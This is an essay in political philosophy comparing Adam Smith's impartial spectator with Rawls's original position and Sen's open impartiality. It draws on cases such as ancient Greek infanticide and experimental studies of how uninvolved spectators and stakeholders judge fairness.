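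Some passages in Smith fit Rawls's reading better. Smith says that people value constitutions only to the extent that they promote the happiness of those who live under them (IV.1.11), and constitutions are what Rawls was writing about. Smith also approves, though uneasily, of executing a sentinel who fell asleep on his watch, reasoning that the many should be preferred to the one when an army's safety is at stake (II.ii.3.11). He describes the patriot as bound to give up his life for "the greater number" (VI.ii.2.2).

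The patriot is the least troublesome of these, because he sacrifices only himself. In his remark about constitutions, Smith doesn't say whether one citizen's happiness can make up for another's misery. The sentinel is a real exception, although Smith treats it as an emergency and says the punishment always seems too severe. In *The Wealth of Nations* he allows a government to sacrifice the ordinary laws of justice to public utility only in cases of "the most urgent necessity".

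A utilitarian could also accept Smith's ban on injury as a useful rule. Rawls himself says that utilitarians explain strict rules of justice as precepts that people do better to follow almost without exception. Since Smith defends the ban partly by saying that society's security depends on it, the ban alone can't settle whether his spectator reasons as a utilitarian. How the spectator reaches his verdict is better evidence, since judging a motive and sharing a victim's resentment don't involve adding one person's feelings to another's.

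The merging objection fails against Smith when someone is injured, but it is less clear whether it does when nobody is. Suppose engineers find a spring that could supply all three towns, none of which has a right to it yet. A plan that gives nearly all the water to Alder takes nothing from Cedar, so the ban doesn't apply. Smith's spectator would not automatically choose the largest total, but Smith gives him no other rule for dividing the water.

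### Impartial as an outsider or as the litigants' agent

Rawls also thinks people should define impartiality "from the standpoint of the litigants themselves". On his view, the people with competing claims choose, as equals, the principles for settling those claims, and anyone who later judges between them acts as their agent. The family friend could still divide the estate, but she would apply principles the siblings would have chosen under fair conditions. The utilitarian spectator takes nobody's side only because he has lost track of whose desires are whose, and Rawls says this "mistakes impersonality for impartiality".

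Ben-Moshe denies that Smith's spectator is impersonal, and he relies on two kinds of sympathy in Smith's book. In the kind described in Part I, the friend imagines herself in the sister's situation. A friend who dislikes draughty old houses might feel only relief at the thought of selling this one. In Part VII, Smith says we can imagine being the other person, with that person's character (VII.iii.1.4). The friend then imagines being a woman who has lived in the house for six years and loves it. She does the same for the brother and compares the two perspectives without merging them.

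But if the friend felt exactly what the sister feels, she would approve of all of it. Carrasco explains how judgment is still possible by comparing it to two overlaid maps. One shows the situation as the sister experiences it, and the other shows how an impartial person would respond to the same circumstances. The friend needs the first map to understand the sister and the second to judge her.

Ben-Moshe also argues that Smith and Rawls are closer on impartiality than Rawls realised. On this reading, people construct the spectator's standpoint from their dealings with others in their own society, so those who will live under the principles can take it up themselves. This version of Smith would share with Rawls what Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, calls artificial impartiality. Contract theorists usually assume that only the participants in a scheme should decide how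 to run it. Participants are biased, so they have to adopt an imagined impartial perspective, and the result is artificial impartiality. Frazer's classic example is the original position.

Rawls's phrase about litigants doesn't fit his own theory very well either. Behind the veil of ignorance, the brother and sister don't know that there is a house or which of them did the nursing, so they are hardly litigants. Scanlon's participants fit the phrase better because they know exactly what burdens each principle would place on them.

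Still, Rawls is right to ask about authority. If the brother would have chosen a principle himself under fair conditions, he has some reason to accept it when it goes against him. It is less obvious why he should accept the friend's feelings about his case. Ben-Moshe answers with Smith's claim that a moral being must account for its actions to others. In his view, the authority to demand that account belongs to those who have taken up the spectator's standpoint, because they know what is appropriate to ask of one another. The idea is attractive, but Smith removed his fullest statement of it from the sixth edition, so it is better evidence of what a follower of Smith could say than of Smith's final view.

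### Can a spectator produce principles?

Rawls objects that defining right as what an ideal observer would approve gives us nothing from which to derive principles of justice, even before sympathy is added to the definition. Firth, for example, gave his observer general interests without saying what they were, so nobody can work out what the observer would approve. Rawls accepts that the definition is compatible with his own theory. An ideal observer might approve of exactly those social systems that satisfy the principles chosen behind the veil of ignorance, in which case both theories would be true.

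Together, Rawls's complaints about merging and content create a dilemma for a defender of the spectator. He can't derive any principles without saying something about the spectator's psychology, but if he gives the spectator perfect sympathy, the result is utilitarianism.

Smith's account offers a reply to Rawls, because its spectator has a definite psychology without being perfectly sympathetic. The spectator resents injuries, refuses to share some feelings, and regards each person as one of a multitude and no better than the rest. From these traits we can tell that he would condemn the brother for emptying their father's account before the funeral, and we can probably draw up a list of injuries that no one may commit.

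Smith's account doesn't yet give us a theory of how a society should distribute wealth. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that by "distributive justice" Smith meant a private virtue, using one's own goods properly in generosity and charity, and not a task for the state. AdamSmithWorks says in *Readings of Smith by Contemporary Political Philosophers* that Smith's spectator judges the feelings and conduct of individuals, while the spectator as Rawls defines it judges whole social systems. So anyone who wants principles for institutions has to add something to Smith's account.

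### Spectators who make an agreement

Rawls himself suggested one addition when he asked what benevolence would require if it kept people distinct. Following Thomas Nagel, he imagined someone who knows that he is about to split into all the members of a society, each with a separate life and memories. This person isn't gambling on which one he will be, since he will become all of them, but none of them will enjoy another's gains. Rawls thinks it is still unclear what this person would choose, although Rawls's own two principles now look more plausible than maximising the total.

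If the person were about to become all three towns, he could no longer tell himself that Alder's water would make up for Cedar's drought. But concern for all three wouldn't tell him what to do when their claims conflict. Rawls says benevolence is "at sea" in such cases, and concludes that a love of mankind that treats people as separate individuals needs principles of justice from outside itself.

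Ben-Moshe combines this idea with Smith's spectator and a contract. Each person takes up the spectator's standpoint, with full knowledge of the situation, and imagines the position of every other member of society as that member experiences it. People then compare their verdicts and agree on general principles. They are informed and sympathetic, unlike Rawls's parties, who are ignorant and unconcerned with one another, but Ben-Moshe expects both groups to reach similar conclusions.

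Smith has a fairly strong argument for equal basic liberties. A person who sees herself as no better than anyone else can't claim a freedom for herself and deny it to others, and she can easily imagine the resentment of someone who lacked it. He also wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that a sovereign violates justice by hurting one order of citizens merely to benefit another.

Ben-Moshe's account of wealth draws on Smith's sympathy for the poor. Smith thought it only equitable that the people who feed, clothe and house everyone else should be tolerably well fed, clothed and housed themselves. Ben-Moshe argues that everyone's interests count equally from the spectator's standpoint, so any departure from equal shares must be justifiable to those who have gained least. He thinks this could lead to equal shares, or to a principle that permits inequalities as long as they don't unreasonably disadvantage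 the worst-off. The difference principle is a strong candidate but not the only one.

These possibilities lead to very different choices among the three economies used to illustrate the difference principle. Equal shares select the one that pays everyone £20,000, while the difference principle selects the one that pays the poorest £25,000. The third, which pays the poorest £24,000 and the richest far more, may also be acceptable if £1,000 a year is not an unreasonable loss for the poorest. The result depends almost entirely on what "unreasonably" means, which the spectators still have to decide.

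### Does the agreement do any work?

Ben-Moshe says openly that people who have taken up the spectator's standpoint will need a contract, but it is less clear what the contract adds. The two spectators whom the towns consulted both put plan R first. Their agreement made the towns more confident in R, but each spectator had already judged R best for their own reasons. Without R, they disagreed about all the remaining plans, and their shared standpoint gave them no way to settle the disagreement.

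Ordinary negotiators in this position trade concessions, but impartial spectators can't do that in good faith, because a judge who thinks plan Q is unfair has no reason to call it fair in return for a favour. Spectators can look for new facts or vote, but a contract theorist would ask why the losing side should accept a decision made by counting opinions.

Agreement in Ben-Moshe's proposal is therefore most useful as a check on error. If several informed and impartial people independently reach the same verdict, their agreement is some evidence that none of them has misjudged the case. Agreement has this role in Smith's account of how people form general rules, whereas in the contract tradition it is supposed to justify the principle. Ben-Moshe has shown how spectators could discuss principles, but the authority of those principles still comes from the spectators' standpoint.

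Rawls avoids disagreement by putting the parties behind a veil of ignorance, where they all have the same information and the same reasons. Ben-Moshe restores their knowledge of particular lives, which should help them judge the hardships each principle would impose. But informed people can weigh the same hardship differently, and his account has no way to prevent this.

### How much either theory proves

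Ben-Moshe concedes that he has not deduced any principles of justice from the spectator's standpoint. He has argued that some are likely to emerge from it and that utilitarian ones are not. In his defence, he says that Rawls didn't deduce his principles either. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls admitted that the ideal of deductive reasoning can't be fully attained, since people in the original position could appeal to indefinitely many considerations and every conception of justice has some in its favour.

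Ben-Moshe suggests that Rawls might have judged the spectator less harshly if he had reconsidered it after making this concession. But Rawls had never claimed to have a proof. In *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that he was aiming at "a kind of moral geometry" but that his reasoning would fall far short of it because it was "highly intuitive throughout". He gave the parties a short list of traditional theories to choose from because he couldn't show that they would find the best of all possible ones. His objection to the spectator was that its definition provided no starting point for such an argument.

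On that narrower point, Rawls still has an advantage. He specifies what the parties know, what they want and which options they may choose, so a critic such as Harsanyi can point to the exact step he rejects. Ben-Moshe's proposal is harder to criticize this precisely, because it is hard to show that informed and sympathetic spectators would not call some inequality reasonable. His proposal makes principles like Rawls's plausible from another starting point, but it doesn't derive them. It is still useful to people who share Smith's view of judgment and don't trust the veil of ignorance.

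Ben-Moshe also limits the proposal to societies that are already fairly liberal and democratic. His forthcoming book has a larger aim, which Cheng (2026) describes in *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality* as connecting human psychology with the possibility of an objective and universal morality.

### Who counts as one of the multitude

Ben-Moshe brings Smith closer to Rawls partly by rejecting Sen's interpretation. Sen emphasizes Smith's advice to examine our conduct as "any other fair and impartial spectator" would. Ben-Moshe replies that Smith was describing the standpoint from which to judge our own conduct, not saying whose opinions or interests to include. The multitude to which a person belongs can vary in size with the purpose. Smith's patriot sees himself as one of a multitude made up of his fellow citizens, and people choosing principles for their own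 country may consider only its citizens.

He is right that Smith's words don't require us to consult foreigners. But if the spectator may ignore outsiders, Alder and Birch could follow him conscientiously and still divide the river without ever considering Cedar. That would be hard to reconcile with Smith's account of justice, which begins with the resentment of whoever has been injured. A spectator who judges an injury has to imagine the victim's situation, wherever the victim lives. Ben-Moshe's limit is easier to defend when a country is sharing out its own wealth than when its decisions harm people elsewhere.

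## Whether outsiders correct a society's own prejudices

The clearest case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* of a prejudice shared by a whole society is infanticide in ancient Greece. Smith says that almost every Greek state, including Athens, let parents abandon a newborn to hunger or wild animals if raising it would be inconvenient (V.2.15). Sen cites this case to show why a society needs judgments from outside. His critics reply that Athenians approved of the practice in good conscience.

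### How custom made infanticide acceptable

Smith thinks the Athenian practice of abandoning infants probably began when people were so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and a child. He finds it more pardonable in those conditions, and he would excuse someone who dropped an infant while fleeing an enemy too strong to resist. Later Greeks abandoned children for much weaker reasons, but by then "uninterrupted custom" had stopped them from seeing how terrible the practice was. Even the philosophers accepted it. According to Smith, Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage it, and Plato agreed.

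Smith believes that custom usually distorts moral judgment less than it distorts taste. People can get used to any style of dress, but no custom would reconcile them to Nero's conduct (V.2.1). Countries also differ harmlessly in their manners. A degree of thrift that looks miserly in a Polish nobleman looks extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam, and each standard broadly suits the place where it is held. Custom does the most damage to judgments about particular practices, such as the Greeks' abandonment of unwanted infants. Smith argues that no society could survive for a moment if its members' general conduct were like that practice (V.2.16).

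An Athenian had other moral beliefs that could have made him question the practice of abandoning infants. Smith says that an infant's helplessness moves even an enemy to pity. An Athenian who praised a soldier for sparing an enemy's baby could have asked why a father was allowed to leave his own to die. He could have noticed this without a foreigner's help, but on Smith's account even Plato and Aristotle failed to.

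### What the veil of ignorance would miss

Rawls's veil of ignorance solves the problem only if newborns are among the people a party might turn out to be. A party who might turn out to be an unwanted infant would reject a rule that let her parents abandon her for convenience. But suppose Athenians believe that a child joins the community only when its father accepts it. They would then have excluded unaccepted newborns before anyone went behind the veil. The parties would represent only adults and accepted children, and the rule would harm none of them.

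In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls extends the full protection of justice to anyone with the capacity for moral personality, including infants, whether or not that capacity has developed yet. But he made that decision when he designed the procedure. Athenians designing their own version would probably have excluded the infants they already ignored.

Sen's term "procedural parochialism" also covers shared factual mistakes, such as a belief that Athenians would starve unless they abandoned some children.

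A foreign observer could help with both mistakes. A traveller from an equally poor city that raises all its children could report that nobody there starves as a result, and the Athenians could send someone to check. She could also tell them that the practice horrifies her. Her horror would show them that people can see the same act differently, and it might make them justify the practice for the first time, though it would not prove them wrong.

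An outsider would have to come from a society that did not share the prejudice. Almost all the Greek states allowed infanticide, so an Athenian who consulted people from a few neighbouring states would probably have heard his own opinion repeated. Asking people from farther away might not have helped either, because Smith believed that all the peoples he called "savage" also practised infanticide.

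Outsiders also tend to notice other people's customs more easily than their own. Smith describes Europeans who were appalled that some North American peoples squeezed their children's heads between boards. These Europeans forgot that fashionable women in Europe had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, despite the diseases this caused (V.1.8). Their hypocrisy did not make them wrong about the boards, and a North American visitor could have returned the criticism. Each society might have learned from the other if both had been willing to listen.

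### Does the spectator repeat what society taught him?

Sen takes Smith's attack on infanticide as evidence that the impartial spectator is meant to look beyond local custom. The political theorist David Golemboski argued in the *European Journal of Political Theory* in 2018 that the attack suggests the opposite. In Smith's account, people develop a conscience by learning how others react to them. An Athenian who imagines how a disinterested onlooker would see him will therefore imagine another Athenian. That onlooker gains nothing from the child's death, but he has grown up with the same custom and sees nothing wrong with it.

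Golemboski illustrates the problem with an enslaved man in Virginia before the Civil War who refuses to work and whose owner punishes him. A judge of that time might take slavery for granted and blame the man for disobeying, while a judge today would blame the owner. Neither judge has anything to gain, yet they disagree about whether slavery's being an established institution should affect the judgment, so freedom from self-interest doesn't settle that question.

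Other scholars read Smith in a similar way. T. D. Campbell called the spectator shorthand for how a member of a social group normally reacts when observing other people's conduct. Bréban and Gilardone report that Fonna Forman-Barzilai regards Smith's theory as one of closed impartiality.

Part VI contains some evidence on the other side. Smith distinguishes the standard of "exact propriety and perfection" from the level of conduct that most people reach, and says that a wise person mainly uses the first. Golemboski accepts that Smith believed in a standard higher than local opinion. The difficulty is how anyone comes to know it. Smith says that people form their idea of it gradually, by observing themselves and others (VI.iii.25), and an Athenian would mostly have observed Athenians. Golemboski points out that if other people are the mirror in which a person sees his own conduct, the mirror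 can be warped, and a person who has never looked in another one has no easy way to tell.

One reply is that people can criticise their society using its own values, a method called immanent critique. In Golemboski's example, people in a society that condemns abortion as a violation of human dignity could use the same belief to question its death penalty. He doesn't think this is enough, because a society's values may conflict, and the need for consistency doesn't determine which ones to give up. People could resolve a clash between older ideas of family honour and newer ideas of women's equality by abandoning either. Similarly, the Athenians could have become consistent by ceasing to pity their enemies' infants.

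Forman-Barzilai tries to explain through Smith's religion how conscience can stand apart from society. Smith calls conscience a "demigod within the breast", partly mortal and partly divine, and she thinks the divine part gives it this independence. Golemboski objects that this would make the spectator unnecessary, because if God tells people what is right, they can ask what God would approve of instead.

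The objection from socialization holds for a person who consults only his imagination. But other people can keep teaching him after childhood, so the objection doesn't show that he can never escape his upbringing.

### Learning from more than one society

Golemboski's own remedy relies on this kind of later learning. He suggests that people should actively study the moral outlooks of other countries, of marginal groups in their own country and of earlier times, so that they have several kinds of onlooker to imagine. They would also need to recognise when a wider view is relevant. An American disputing her tax bill needs to know only American law, but if she is asking whether American taxes are just, she should consider how they look to Europeans who are more committed to a welfare state.

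An Athenian who had lived among people who raised every child could have used this method at home, with no foreigner present. He would remember how his hosts treated unwanted children and imagine what they would say to him. Imagining the response of people he had known is more reliable than inventing an outsider.

Golemboski concedes that studying other traditions works less well when many societies share the same unjust practice. He doesn't expect any tradition to be entirely right, but he hopes that comparing them will reveal a person's bias toward what is familiar. Familiar beliefs are often true, however. If a woman opposes slavery partly because everyone around her does, learning about societies that accepted it gives her a reason to examine her belief, and she may well find that it is justified. Studying other traditions can show her which beliefs to examine, but she still has to judge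 them herself.

### How hearing a foreigner might change someone's mind

Sen relies on real outsiders rather than Smith's inner judge. On Bréban and Gilardone's reading, these outsiders don't have to be good judges. They count as impartial because their experiences and prejudices differ from the group's, and Sen wants as many different outsiders as possible.

This is a weak sense of "impartial". A foreigner with strange prejudices would qualify, and her verdict could be less just than the group's. The method depends on people having different prejudices, which may lead them to question beliefs that none of them had thought to question.

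The political scientist Ian Shapiro questioned Sen's assumptions that people will change their beliefs when neither self-interest nor coercion pushes them to, and that open discussion will make them more impartial. An Athenian could hear the traveller express horror, for example, and decide that foreigners are soft.

Bréban and Gilardone answer Shapiro with Smith's account of how real onlookers influence conscience. They think neutral countries, for instance, could influence the citizens of two warring countries by awakening an impartial spectator within them.

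The same process could have taken place in Athens. Suppose a citizen learns that the traveller can't approve of what he did. This bothers him, so he tries to see the act as she does. He has to picture the child alone on the hillside, something custom had always let him avoid. If he then feels pity and shame, he is relying on his own judgment and no longer on hers.

This is a plausible account of how someone's mind might change, but it can easily fail at the first step, because the citizen has to care what the traveller thinks. Smith's citizens at war cared only about their own side's approval.

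Ian Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, similarly doubts whether people can do what the impartial spectator demands, and questions whether the spectator would be effective in a case like infanticide. He concludes that Sen's openness gives people too little common ground for a dialogue that could challenge entrenched beliefs. They might end up accepting each other's beliefs "in a limbo of fragile co-existence".

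Fraser's worry is more serious for disagreements that measurement cannot settle. The three towns could test the engineer's warning about their river by measuring the flow. The traveller in Athens would have no such test for the question of infanticide, so she would have to start from something the Athenians already accepted, such as their pity for other infants.

The traveller might also misunderstand what she and the Athenians disagree about. Mei (2014), in *Are Reasons Enough?*, uses the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's work to criticise Sen's hope that comparing views from different positions will identify the most reasonable reasons. Mei thinks that people first have to expose and understand the convictions behind those reasons. If an Athenian believes that a newborn doesn't yet belong to the community, the traveller could argue about cruelty without addressing their disagreement. She would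 do better to ask first why he believes this.

### Elmore's defence of Rawls

A contractualist could agree that outsiders are useful but deny that Rawls excluded them. Elmore defends Rawls this way, relying on reflective equilibrium and public reason. He argues that the original position is only one part of a larger theory and that critics should not judge it in isolation.

In reflective equilibrium, people test their considered judgments, the ones they make calmly and without obvious bias, against their principles. Rawls described a narrow version of this method, in which a person only makes her existing views consistent, and a wide version, in which she also considers plausible rival views and the arguments for them. The wide version can't be complete if she ignores how people in other societies think.

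This is a good reply to the charge that Rawls's theory must repeat local prejudices, but it is less helpful to people who don't know that they have left anything out. An Athenian philosopher could have compared every view he had heard of and still found nobody who objected to infanticide. Judging calmly and disinterestedly, he would have approved of it too, so his approval would have been among the considered judgments he started with.

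Public reason is Rawls's name for the kind of argument that citizens owe one another on basic political questions. They should support their proposals with reasons that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. They can use the original position to find and test such reasons, which is the use Elmore has in mind. Public reason limits the kind of reason citizens may give, but it doesn't matter who first thought of the reason. If a citizen repeated the traveller's report that her city feeds all its children, the information would be just as relevant as if he had discovered it himself.

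The traveller's moral argument would be harder to defend. Public reason depends on what fellow citizens could accept, and the Athenians would be deciding whether a newborn was a member of their community. Rawls wrote for democracies that already regard all their citizens as free and equal. Such a society, with a free press and minorities who can speak for themselves, will often hear outside criticism without looking for it.

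Elmore's defence therefore makes the disagreement with Sen much smaller, though Rawls still doesn't require anyone to seek outside criticism.

### A worldwide original position

Contractualists could also remove the distinction between members and outsiders by including everyone in the world. Thomas Pogge proposed such a contract, and Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that international trade and investment already made the world a single scheme of cooperation. Beitz held that the parties should not know which country they belong to, just as Rawls's parties don't know their class.

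In *Justice across Borders*, Sen calls this approach "grand universalism". He says he is attracted to it, and that he read *A Theory of Justice* this way when it first came out. His main objection, the lack of world institutions, is practical. Sen explains in *The Boundaries of Justice* that Thomas Nagel goes further. Nagel thinks only a "minimal humanitarian morality" applies beyond the state, because he finds it very hard to resist Hobbes's view that justice depends on sovereignty. Sen prefers Hume's idea that the boundaries of justice grow as societies have more to do with one another.

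A worldwide contract would protect people against many kinds of national selfishness. A party who didn't know which country she lived in would not agree to let one country poison another's water. She also couldn't defend a practice merely because it was her own society's custom.

The veil of ignorance would be less effective against false beliefs, because whoever sets up the procedure has to decide which general facts the parties know. If some societies think that newborns count morally and others don't, the veil can't settle which view is right. If every society held the same prejudice, it would become part of the contract, and real spectators couldn't correct it either, because they would all share it.

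Sen suggests using the original position less ambitiously, for the many groups that cross national borders. A doctor could ask what commitments she would choose if she didn't know which place she occupied in a community of doctors and patients from several countries. This suits the problem of parochialism quite well, because an Athenian midwife in an international association would meet colleagues who had never seen anyone abandon a child. But members of a profession share prejudices too, and Sen accepts that the demands of a person's different groups will sometimes conflict.

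### People with no stake in the dispute

Michael Frazer thinks that both Sen and the contractualists pay too much attention to imaginary judges. He wants theories of justice to make more use of what he calls natural impartiality, which a person has when she has no reason to favour either side of a dispute, alongside the artificial impartiality that parties have to imagine. Ronald Dworkin imagined castaways dividing the resources of a desert island, and Frazer suggests giving them neighbours on another island, cut off by sharks but close enough to shout advice.

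He argues that people with a stake in a dispute can by nature never be completely impartial. Even saints who cared only about fairness might disagree about what it required, and each would want their own interpretation to win. But having no stake doesn't guarantee impartiality. Parents are notoriously bad at judging fights between their own child and someone else's, and a stranger may take a liking to one side.

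Uninvolved judges can become more impartial by not knowing whom they are judging. Musicians can audition behind a curtain, and a journal can hide an author's name from reviewers. These measures actually withhold information that could bias a judgment, while Rawls's veil only asks people to imagine lacking such information. They don't work for the people in the dispute, who can't forget who they are.

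Frazer also expects that people with a stake will judge more fairly if they can consult someone who has none. He knew of no experiments that had tested this, but he cites a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which students predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they learned how an acquaintance had felt about the same person than when they read that person's detailed profile. This is only indirect evidence, because predicting enjoyment is different from judging fairly. Frazer thinks consulting others should work even better for impartial judgments, since they don't depend on personal taste, but that assumes impartial people will usually agree.

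Natural impartiality also does nothing to remove a shared prejudice. Four people in Athens show why.

| | Grew up with infanticide | Comes from a people who raise every child |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake | A father who doesn't want another child | A foreign trader who sells abandoned infants as slaves |
| Has no stake | A childless neighbour | A traveller passing through |

The neighbour is impartial and might judge a dispute between two Athenians over a debt very fairly, but he will see nothing wrong with abandoning a child. The trader knows that other societies live differently, but he profits from the abandonment of children. Only the traveller is both impartial and aware of how other societies live, though she probably knows less about Athens than the father or the neighbour does.

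It can also be difficult to tell who has no stake. Frazer points out that each side has an interest in presenting one of its own allies as neutral. The traveller might turn out to be working for the trader. People may have to rely on their own artificial impartiality to decide which outsiders to trust, which is harder when the two sides already distrust each other.

### Limits on who gets a hearing

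Sen's procedure could also overwhelm people with advice. Clare and Horn (2010), in *Sen and Sensibility*, argue that his open impartiality is too open because it requires people to listen to every perspective, even those that turn out to be irrelevant. They defend a more bounded version, which they think would be more workable with either Smith's spectator or Rawls's original position.

They also argue that Sen's doubts about agreement undermine his own theory. Sen wants people to judge societies by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and to assess these through open discussion. But he says that reasonable people will not all agree on one set of principles. If he is right, an even larger and more varied group seems unlikely to agree on which capabilities matter most. Sen can reply that people need only a partial ordering, but that may not help a government choose between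 spending on schools and spending on hospitals.

Clare and Horn are right that nobody can listen to everyone, but it matters how people set the limits. If a group hears only the views it already considers relevant, it will exclude the views it most needs. The Athenians would not have invited anyone to discuss infanticide, because they didn't think there was anything to discuss. It would be safer to limit the number of speakers and choose some because their societies have different customs. The group could also let its own dissenters nominate a few.

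### Outsiders' knowledge, standing and accountability

Even a carefully chosen outsider may know too little about the people she is judging. If the traveller had never been through a famine, she might condemn a starving parent whom Smith would excuse. A good judgment requires both the Athenians' knowledge of their own circumstances and the traveller's knowledge that people can live differently.

Smith was himself a distant observer of other societies, and in Part V he makes some very poor judgments. Relying on travellers' reports, he crudely stereotypes "savage" peoples everywhere as habitually deceitful and claims that even torture can't make them reveal what they want to hide (V.2.11). Yet in the same chapter he praises the courage of enslaved Africans and condemns the slave traders as "the refuse of the jails of Europe" (V.2.9), a criticism his own society badly needed to hear.

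Philosophers also disagree about how much authority an outsider's judgment should have. Bréban and Gilardone quote Sen admitting in 1992 that Smith's model lacks the ethical force of an arrangement that everyone involved has agreed to. An Athenian could accept that the traveller was right and still deny that she was entitled to make laws for Athens. That is a good reason to treat outsiders as advisers, but a much weaker reason to ignore this traveller, because the infants never agreed to the custom either.

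An adviser also does not have to live with the results of her advice. If Athens banned infanticide and some poor families then went hungry, the traveller would not have to feed them, and the citizens could not vote her out of office. They could ask her to explain her reasons, disclose whom she works for and help them find out how other cities support poor parents. But making her liable for any harm that followed would give her a stake in the decision, and she would lose the natural impartiality that made her worth consulting.

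## What experiments with uninvolved judges have found

In a typical experiment on impartial judgment, two people earn some money and a third decides how to divide it between them. Economists call the third person a spectator, after Smith, and the two earners stakeholders, meaning people who stand to gain or lose. The spectator's own pay is the same whatever she decides. Researchers compare her division with the ones stakeholders think fair. Sometimes they also compare it with the choices of veiled stakeholders, who will receive one of the shares but don't yet know which.

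Suppose two workers earn £12 between them, and one packed twice as many boxes as the other. The faster worker thinks it would be fair for him to get £8, and the slower one thinks they should get £6 each. If uninvolved spectators give the faster worker £7.50 on average, researchers can measure how far each worker's view is from the spectators' average. This doesn't show whether the spectators are right, because they may share a prejudice about how work should be rewarded.

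### How taking a side changes what looks fair

The best-known experiments on stakeholders use a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), the two sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and have half an hour to settle. Every five minutes of delay costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they fail to agree, the driver must pay the $30,560 that a judge awarded after reading the same file. In earlier experiments with this case, people playing the motorcyclist predicted an award that was, on average, almost twice as large as the one predicted by people playing the driver.

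Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this work and conclude that people's roles bias their judgments of fairness, and that this bias makes negotiations fail. The second claim was uncertain at first, because stubbornness might lead people both to exaggerate their own case and to refuse to settle, without the bias causing the failures.

A 1995 experiment varied when people learned which side of a dispute they were on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Some participants learned their role before reading the file. Others read it, predicted the award and judged what would be fair before learning their role. This second group made their judgments behind a very thin veil of ignorance, which hid only their role, and they settled more often than the first group.

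The researchers asked both groups what a neutral third party would think fair. Participants who already knew their role were therefore doing roughly what Smith recommends, but they still favoured their own side. Imagining a spectator evidently offers little protection against bias once a person has a case to win.

The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their roles early were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller. Their statistical comparison with the original favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still regard the replication as successful, and they traced the drop in settlements entirely to people giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

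Telling people about the bias did not help in earlier studies, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better when Babcock and colleagues tried it with 98 business students. Only 4% of the pairs who made the lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676.

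Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave 468 American law students the role of lawyer for one side in an injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, but the bias in their views of a fair settlement persisted. One possible reason is that a prediction can turn out to be wrong, whereas no event will show a lawyer that her idea of fairness was biased.

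The gap between two sides also doesn't show which one is biased. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which someone who had worked seven hours received $25, and participants said what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Those who imagined having worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined having worked seven said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, so the people who stood to gain from a high figure were closer to equal pay. An arbitrator who split the difference would have chosen a figure further from equal pay than theirs.

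### Do people without a stake agree more?

The economist James Konow added spectators to this kind of comparison in *The Moral High Ground* (2008), in which 1,383 students at an American university answered questions about invented cases. In one case, a regulator must decide how much a pulp mill should cut the waste it discharges into a river. Some students imagined living near the mill and others working there, while the spectators read that the mill was in another part of the country. Konow asked all of them what should happen, rather than what they would prefer.

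Konow also varied what they knew. Some read only the basic facts, while others learned what each level of reduction would do for the river and how many jobs it would eliminate, which he counts as relevant information. He counts the opposing demands of the labour union and the local homeowners' association as irrelevant. He put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured the average gap between opposing stakeholders across six cases.

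| Information | Average gap between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Basic facts only | 14.6 points |
| With relevant information | 2.6 points |
| With irrelevant information | 8.4 points |
| With both | 8.9 points |

When people had only the basic facts, the spectators' average answer fell between those of the two sides in all six cases. Konow treats this as evidence that spectators are unbiased. It is fairly weak evidence, since the experiment on hourly pay shows that the fairest answer may lie at one end.

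Better evidence comes from a case with an obvious standard, equal hourly pay. Konow (2006), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, reports only the spectators' answers from the same project. Adam and Bill stuffed envelopes for a total of $100, Adam for eight hours and Bill for three. Spectators gave Adam $73.40 on average, close to the $72.70 he would get from equal hourly pay. If they would have judged Messick and Sentis's workers the same way, the people who imagined working ten hours were hardly biased.

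Konow found that spectators disagreed with one another about as much as stakeholders on the same side did, though Smith's admirers might expect spectators to agree more. He measured disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of people's answers from their group's average. Relevant information reduced this variance by roughly 40% in both groups.

These figures suggest that self-interest caused only a small part of the disagreement. With the basic facts alone, the variance among stakeholders on the same side was about 700, so a typical answer was some 26 points from the group's average. Combining two equally large groups whose averages are 14.6 points apart adds only

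(14.6 / 2)² ≈ 53.

Most of the disagreement would remain even if nobody had a stake. Relevant information reduces the typical distance from the average to about 20 points, which is still far from unanimity.

In Konow's shorter version of the motorcycle case, spectators who knew little about the motorcyclist's losses awarded him $55,157 on average. Those who learned that he had lost about $3,000 in earnings and had medical bills of around $12,000 awarded an average of $33,245, close to the real judge's $30,560. But a typical informed spectator's award still differed from that average by about $20,000. So the brother and sister who consult a single family friend could get a very unusual opinion, even if the average opinion of a hundred friends would be sensible.

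Konow found that relevant information reduced disagreement among spectators in all eight of the cases he tested, and significantly in seven. He thinks they share the same values and disagree partly because they guess differently about missing facts. In some cases, spectators may have agreed more because the added passage gave them a number to copy. In one, for example, a company's analysts recommend spending $1 billion on its film division. But agreement also increased in the pulp mill case, where the new passage contained several possible figures, and in a case about a magazine merger, where it contained none.

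Konow's definition of relevance has a more serious problem. He counts information as relevant if it produces a large, statistically significant shift in the spectators' average judgment. By this definition, if spectators lowered the payment for six years of nursing when they learned that the nurse was a daughter, her sex would be relevant. Konow's method can identify which facts change uninvolved people's judgments, but if all the spectators share a prejudice, it will count that prejudice as part of their common values.

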